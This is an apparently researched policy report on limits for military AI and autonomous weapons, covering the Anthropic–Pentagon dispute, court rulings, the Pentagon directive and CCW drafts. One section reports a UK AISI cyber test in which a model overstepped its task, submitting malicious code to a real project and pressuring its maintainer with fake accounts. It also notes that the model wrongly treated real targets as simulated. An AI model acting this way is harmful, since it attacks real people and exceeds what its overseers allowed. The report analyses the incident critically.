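The study is relevant to software that recommends courses of action to commanders, but it provides no evidence on whether a drone can recognise a tank. A reviewer who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but real crises often have deadlines. Payne concludes that testers need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

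### An attack that nobody authorised

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' ability to break into computer systems by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

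The test conditions were unusual. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public models were off. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in nine of 43 attempts, or 21%. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports ten such attempts out of 122 across all the models tested, so the other models did this once in 79 attempts. All the attempts involved the same challenge, so the 21% applies to that challenge and does not measure how often Mythos 5 exceeds its instructions in general.

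AISI had set the goal in this case, so the fault lay in how the model pursued it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why it happened. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though less often.

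This result matters most for systems that receive a broad mission and work out their own plan. A missile with a simple image-recognition program has no way to attack someone's software. An army that wanted to use a model for offensive hacking would also have to turn off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the test conditions may be closer to military use than to civilian use.

The finding also undermines an easy test of legal compliance, because a reviewer could ask a model whether it may attack a wounded soldier, get the right answer, and still learn little about what the model would do. Armies train and test their systems largely in exercises, so a model that misclassifies a real war as another exercise could be dangerous.

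AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often. They also said more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real operations.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Myers West think AI companies have replaced the strict standards of safety-critical engineering with weaker ones of their own. In fields such as nuclear power, safety engineering starts with a decision about how much risk society will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis during the Cold War, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system in a particular setting stays within the limit. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept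 it.

Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels, which set how often a safety system may fail when needed. The last column below comes from applying the formula for failure-free testing to the highest failure rate in each level.

| Level | Permitted failure rate | Trials without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
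| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", or using the vocabulary of this tradition without its substance. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use because it meets a threshold someone else has set. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described setting a target on the basis of a safety case, which lets the developer choose its own threshold. In other documents, companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how small the probability has to be.

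Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, rather than vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on puzzles or exam questions cannot show that it is fit to help select targets.

This criticism applies to Anthropic's reliability-based limit on autonomous weapons. Amodei named no error rate or test that would change his mind, so the company can decide for itself when the limit no longer applies, much as manufacturers of the M85 bomblet could choose which duds to count.

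Khlaaf argues from Anthropic's statement that if the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias weakens human approval as a safeguard. Her argument is less convincing when an analyst has hours to decide and can check the original intelligence. She also says that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate, but such figures depend on the questions asked. Testers choose hard questions to tell good models apart, and military work includes easier tasks.

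Khlaaf and Myers West also reject comparisons with human performance. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a similar average error rate does not mean a similar risk. They are right that an average can hide new dangers. But they acknowledge that the older risk literature left out human performance because people could not do the work of a nuclear reactor. That reason does not apply to many autonomous weapons, because soldiers can do the same work. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether banning a weapon would save civilians or cause more deaths.

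Other safety engineers share much of the complaint but think AI companies' methods can be repaired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree that safety cases for frontier models differ greatly from traditional ones. They say an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because test planes didn't crash. AI developers instead mostly test a finished model and argue that they found nothing wrong. They warn that this can turn into "paper safety", in which developers use a document to approve a decision they have already made.

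Feakins and colleagues nevertheless find considerable rigour in the AI researchers' tests and want to make them part of a proper safety case. They apply traditional hazard analysis, for example, to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Khlaaf and Myers West had treated worries about a model's own intentions as largely speculative and a distraction from ordinary safety work. AISI's incident, in which a model attacked a real project without authorisation, supports Feakins and colleagues on this point. Safety engineers have good reason to include such attacks in their hazard analysis, whatever causes them.

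Neither pair of methods determines how many mistaken deaths are acceptable. Feakins and colleagues can improve the argument that a system meets a threshold, but someone still has to choose that threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to choose it through public deliberation, which they admit could take decades. Until then, armies and their suppliers set the threshold, often without publishing it.

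### Researchers' letters and testimony

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They expected such weapons to be feasible within years. Their main fear was an arms race that would make them cheap and common, and useful for assassinations and attacks on ethnic groups. At this stage the researchers were not arguing that the weapons would fail, and more reliable weapons would make these dangers worse.

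In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies sent a similar warning to the members of the CCW, adding that hackers could turn the weapons against their owners. The same institute published a more openly categorical pledge in 2018. Its signatories, including Google DeepMind, said that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life, and promised not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

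Recent research bases its arguments more on unreliability, partly because there are now models to test. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, base their case on escalation in wargames and on the lack of dependable solutions. They also say that any agreement would be hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked identical from the outside. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help invent one.

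Evidence of this kind has influenced legislators. In 2023 a committee of the British House of Lords, after hearing from researchers and officers, urged the government to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It warned that enemies could hack such a system or poison its training data, and that officers might mistake its statistical guesses for facts. Courts have also considered the unpredictability of models in the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

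On military AI, the US Congress has shown most interest in nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass, but the defence act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Members of Congress may have been worried about unreliable machines, but neither text mentions an error rate, so a more reliable model would not by itself end either restriction.

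*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack with conventional weapons. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to some urgent defensive uses. The proposal responds to a question in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) about how people can keep control of warfare at machine speed.

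The five-second rule would still apply as accuracy improved. But five seconds is only enough time to stop an attack that looks obviously wrong, not to check the intelligence behind a target. Commanders would also have more reason to use the waiver as enemy weapons became faster, so the rule could protect fewer people over time.

### Who tests the weapons?

A limit based on unreliability requires people who can determine how reliable a weapon is. In the United States, much of that work depends on the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 because legislators did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services carry out the trials, but the office approves the plans for testing major weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress.

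In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46. Khlaaf said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that the cut signalled faster adoption of AI without the checks that had existed since the 1980s. She was commenting on four Pentagon contracts for frontier AI, and said that proper testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the contracts allowed.

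The Pentagon had earlier set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models for defence. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that it tested general capabilities instead of following established military practice. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had warned that commercial models had security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operational use.

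Hegseth justified the cut by arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that he has also called the purchase of new weapons "unacceptably slow". Soldiers may indeed die waiting for equipment that works. Some supporters of faster adoption deny that safety and speed conflict. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* calls the conflict a "false dichotomy", on the grounds that the best-performing AI is also the safest.

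Factual errors have fallen as models have improved, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' test and still made far more false statements than Gemini 4 Carbon. Similarly, KataGo lost to a weaker Go player. Even if the best-performing system were always the safest one available, someone would have to test it to learn whether it was safe enough.

Cutting the number of testers delays a weapon if the armed forces must prove it reliable. If critics must prove it dangerous instead, the same cut makes a dangerous weapon more likely to reach the battlefield.

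## How have AI companies' own limits on military use held up?

A company that sells an AI model can bar armed forces from using it for certain tasks, even if military testers approve. Google and OpenAI ruled out whole areas of military work but later withdrew those promises. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a security risk.

### Promises that companies withdrew

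In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June, under this pressure, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. These limits did not depend on the technology's error rate and had no end date. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

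In February 2025 Google deleted the list and promised instead to use human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law. Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by citing global competition and their view that democracies should lead in AI. They did not argue that AI weapons had become accurate enough to trust.

OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then dropped those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

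Both bans ended because the companies had come to want work that the bans excluded or seemed to exclude, not because a model had passed a test. OpenAI's old wording also made no distinction between software that finds bugs in a military network and software that picks targets, and a ban that broad gives a company a good reason to rewrite it later.

Both bans were also easy to drop. A company can change its policy by editing a web page, whereas Finland had to give six months' notice to leave the landmine treaty. A contract is harder to change because the customer has to agree, and Anthropic had written its limits into the terms on which the Pentagon used its models.

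### Anthropic's two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail, drawing partly on emails between the two sides. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had versions called Claude Gov, built for national security work. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for the public. By January 2026 they allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

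At first these two exceptions caused no trouble. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exceptions. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

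According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, its dispute with Anthropic was mostly about who decides how the military may use AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would ever hold "veto power" over his department.

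He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He kept both exceptions and said that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability.

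President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract.

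### Wrong, or only too early?

Anthropic gave different reasons to different audiences. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei presented both exceptions largely as engineering advice. He wrote on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. Even the objection to surveillance was partly technical, since Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

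In the same month, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments. Anthropic later told Lin's court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

These reasons are compatible, and it makes sense for a supplier to give the technical one first, because it can then tell a customer what its product can't do without accusing the customer of planning something immoral. Its engineers also know more about Claude's failures than about the ethics of war.

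But critics could then read the weapons limit as a delay that treats autonomous weapons as premature rather than wrong. Amodei's February statement supports this reading, since he objected that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today", which leaves open that they could exist later. Other people cared less about the company's reason than about the fact that it had refused its own government and accepted heavy losses.

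The critics are right about the argument, but it makes no practical difference until somebody can plausibly argue that the models are good enough.

Anthropic has released several stronger models since February, including Mythos and Fable 5, but it has not announced that any of them is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) still reported the company's position that AI was "not yet reliable enough" for that use. Mythos 5's unauthorised attack during the British government's test gives that claim some recent support. But a company that bases its limit on reliability will have to make the case again for each new model, while its own salespeople advertise that model as better than the last.

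A limit that depends on circumstances also needs someone to judge when those circumstances have changed. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that a private company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from its usage policy. Still, Michael had a practical point, since no commander wants to phone a software company during an attack, and a rule without exceptions would at least have made the call unnecessary.

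### OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes"

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. It published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

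OpenAI also relied on technical barriers. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and that it would control its own safety software. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed this safety layer as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract forbids what the government's rules already forbid. It is not based on AI's unreliability or on a principle about killing. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every strike, and a weapon that met the policy would presumably meet this part of the contract too. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if officials later relaxed them. If courts agreed, the clause could outlast the policy it refers to, but its limits would still be ones the government had set.

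The clause appeals to the Pentagon because OpenAI does not decide which military uses are acceptable. That also makes the clause less likely to cause a dispute, but a limit the Pentagon accepts easily may not restrain it much.

### Lin's rulings for Anthropic

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each label in a different court. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over the first and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the second.

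Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels she had ruled on and allowed federal employees and contractors to keep using Claude. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The government's case relied on a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, or that the model could "drift" and get worse as the company fed it new data.

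Anthropic submitted evidence against each of these fears, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down inside the Pentagon's systems, and it cannot see what users ask. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Because Anthropic can't monitor the deployed model or shut it down, it has no technical means of enforcing its two exceptions. If the Pentagon broke them in secret, the company might never find out.

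By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that this left only "trust" as a reason for singling out Anthropic, and that the government's distrust came from the company's public criticism. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the label was arbitrary and that the law Hegseth had cited did not authorize it.

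Lin's ruling protects a company that argues publicly for a limit, but it does not require any government to accept the limit. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Lin did not decide whether AI is too unreliable for use in autonomous weapons or whether a supplier should be able to forbid that use.

### How judges used unpredictability against the company

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the second label while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

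At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

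Anthropic had argued for months that its models were too unpredictable to control weapons. Katsas and Rao treated that unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic's product altogether.

Amodei feared that a model would attack when it shouldn't. Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), was more concerned that a model would refuse to act when a commander needed it. He warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

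Reducing the number of requests a model wrongly carries out can increase the number it wrongly refuses, and vice versa. Suppose a model handles 10,000 military requests, wrongly carries out 20 and wrongly refuses 50. If more cautious training changes those numbers to 5 and 200, Anthropic could reasonably call the new version safer, while a commander could reasonably call it less dependable. "Not reliable enough" was therefore a risky phrase for a supplier to use, because its customer could agree but mean that the model refused too often.

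Unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept buying from its rivals, whose models are black boxes too. The majority needed something more, and it pointed to three facts:

- Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks.
- These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an ongoing operation abroad, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

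The last two look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals she discusses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Lin could not tell from the record she had whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality of the operation or its legality. Before the Pentagon imposed the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

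Even so, the majority's worry is reasonable for a buyer. Soldiers who depend on a model need to know in advance what it will refuse, and a supplier that trains refusals into its products makes this harder. That is a good reason to test the model or choose another, but less clearly a reason to bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

Katsas also remarked that AI would be "totally different" in three months, which is less time than passed between the May hearing and the September decision. The remark doesn't apply well to a model already in use, since Claude stays the same until the Pentagon installs a new version. But it does suggest that courts are poorly placed to decide whether a model is reliable enough, because evidence about one version could be out of date before an appeal is over.

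### "What Anthropic does, not why"

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Its reasoning conflicts with Lin's in places, but the two laws also differ. The table compares the decisions.

| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The last act the law lists | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
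| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish the company's criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | The label is unlawful | The label stands |

The September case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this described hostile states and other bad actors. The majority consulted a dictionary and decided that manipulating something can mean controlling it skilfully, without any bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the question for the majority was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

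Henderson used the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, so Anthropic was not a supply chain risk. (Clearinghouse's summary gives the opposite conclusion, apparently because a "not" is missing.) She pointed out that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable immediately becomes a risk. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now count as manipulation.

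Each reading has some support in the text. Sabotage and malice come just before "otherwise manipulate", which suggests Congress had hostile acts in mind. But Congress also wrote "any person", whereas the law in Lin's case requires an adversary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) thinks the majority relied too heavily on the dictionary and too little on what members of Congress said the law was for.

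If a company's motive is irrelevant, so is its reason for setting a limit. The majority treated the exception for weapons, which Anthropic defended with evidence about reliability, the same way as the one for surveillance, which it defended mainly on principle. Neither declaring autonomous weapons immoral nor publishing an error rate would have helped the company in this court, because its refusal of a term that the Pentagon considered essential was enough for the majority.

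The majority also addressed who may set the threshold, writing that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This is a particular problem for limits based on unreliability, because they are claims about risk, and American judges tend to defer to the government about risks to national security. A court may accept a company's facts about the technology and still leave the conclusion to the government.

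The one outside brief supporting the government made a similar argument about accountability. According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the brief argued that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The concern is serious, since nobody elected Amodei, but it more easily justifies choosing a different supplier than labelling the first one a danger.

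### Engineers and theologians on the same side

Many more groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, former judges and civil liberties organisations. Two of the briefs defend the same limit on different grounds.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, warned in a personal capacity that present AI systems cannot identify targets reliably enough or weigh an objective against the harm to bystanders as a person would. They also argued that, until laws govern such uses, the limits developers set for themselves are an important safeguard.

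The other came from Catholic moral theologians and ethicists. They drew on the Church's teaching about human dignity and just war, which holds that people must keep moral responsibility for decisions to kill. Pope Francis had told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The theologians' objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine, while the engineers' warning about targets would not. The engineers' point about missing laws is harder to classify, because it depends on whether Congress passes adequate rules, regardless of how well the models perform. On this view, companies should set limits because nobody else has, which supports a company's refusal but doesn't settle what the permanent rule should be.

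An argument from reliability probably makes such alliances easier. A retired general who expects to need autonomous weapons one day can support a company that objects to using unready ones, and so can a theologian who objects to all of them. The two would find it harder to agree on what to do once the weapons work. In this case the breadth of the alliance did not help, because the majority's test did not take anyone's reasons into account.

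### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling.

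The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly about a dispute over military technology. The government has also appealed against Lin's provisional order, so that part of the dispute may not be settled either.

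A win would remove the label and make it safer for other companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it would not bring the two exceptions back into force. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Anthropic has not given up either limit, but they bind only customers who agree to them in a contract.

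## Which kind of limit do governments write into their rules on autonomous weapons?

OpenAI's contract leaves the limits on autonomous weapons to American law and Pentagon policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is mostly about reliability. The draft rules that states have discussed at the CCW are based on more varied reasons. In November 2026 those states failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. They argued mainly about whether new rules should be binding, and much less about why autonomous weapons need limits.

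### The Pentagon's directive

The directive sets conditions for developing and fielding autonomous weapons but does not ban any kind of them. Its best-known condition is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must give the Pentagon "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

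Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A new version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This partly addresses the problem that old tests are weak evidence of how updated software will perform.

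Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including systems that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. The exemption can therefore cover a gun such as the Phalanx but not a weapon that selects people. This is the closest the directive comes to treating the killing of people as a special case, but it requires more scrutiny of such weapons rather than banning them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

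The directive also has a narrow scope. It does not cover mines, cyber operations or software that is not part of a weapon, so most systems that only advise commanders fall outside it. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The directive's testing rules set a reliability-based limit but give no figure for it. A Pentagon under secretary is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department that wants the weapons also decides how reliable they must be. The testing office, whose staff Hegseth halved in 2025, is responsible for setting standards for realistic trials and for collecting data once a weapon is in service.

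The clause on human judgment is harder to classify because the directive gives no reason for it. The same words appeared in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and CNAS (2023) called them a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. The clause sets no error rate, so it would still apply if weapons became more accurate. But as officials come to trust the machines, they may decide, without changing the text, that less human judgment is "appropriate".

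Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision left the phrase ambiguous and that the directive makes autonomous weapons easier to develop and acquire. The second point fairly describes the directive's purpose, since the Pentagon wrote it to approve weapons safely. The directive can restrain a weapon only if reviewers are willing to refuse approval.

The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026, although Tan argued in July that its definitions needed updating. The larger change is organisational. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026).

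*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass a law. They described the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means using cheap drones to defeat expensive weapons. The mission statement does not mention testing or human judgment.

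The directive would still apply to the command's weapons, and people will probably pilot many of them remotely. But a command with a mandate for speed and large numbers will want quick approvals, and drone software may need changes every few weeks. Officials could hire more reviewers or count fewer changes as "substantial".

### The ICRC's two proposed bans

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. For all others it wanted restrictions, such as limits on the kind of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians, along with effective human supervision.

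The ban on unpredictable weapons is reliability-based. In 2021, the ICRC justified the ban on targeting people by citing both ethical considerations and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight.

Five years later the emphasis depended on the audience. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the public that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as Kampmark (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, reports. That is a categorical objection. But the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the same month, supports the ban with three more practical arguments:

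- The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Police and security forces might use them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort.
- Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might obtain them.

Better recognition would weaken the first argument. The second is partly about judgement, since a police officer who recognises a suspect still has to decide whether force is necessary at all. Better recognition would hardly weaken the third argument and might strengthen it, because a weapon that can find one particular person is more useful to an assassin.

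The wording of the proposed ban would outlast some of these arguments. It would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. Like that definition, the ban contains no error rate, so it would cover even a perfectly accurate weapon of this kind.

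The ICRC also wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Its example of a riskier target is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A better camera might not help, because the bus looks the same in both cases.

### What the UN's experts drafted

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument" for the CCW, "without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting clauses before anyone had agreed that the result would be a treaty. Their draft of 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks.

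Its strongest clause prohibits "in all circumstances" the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that armies cannot use lawfully. The wording is absolute, but except for unnecessary suffering, the ban is based on what the weapon cannot do. The clause also excludes very little. A weapon that can't tell a farmer from a fighter might still be lawful against warships far from the coast, so the clause might not prohibit it.

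A second prohibition is more demanding because it depends on the situation. Armies may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". The same weapon could be allowed at sea but prohibited in a city. As engineers make weapons more predictable, this clause will permit them in more places.

The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it says is "needed to ensure" that the weapons comply with international law. That reason would be much weaker if a machine could comply without supervision. A state could instead hold that people must control killing because they are answerable for it, in which case an error-free weapon would need as much control as an error-prone one.

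The control clause had already weakened. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft of November 2024 still prohibited autonomous weapons that operated without such control. By December 2025 the clause only described control as necessary and listed measures that states "should" take. These included limiting the number of attacks a weapon may make alone, making sure people can switch it off in time, and stopping it from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning.

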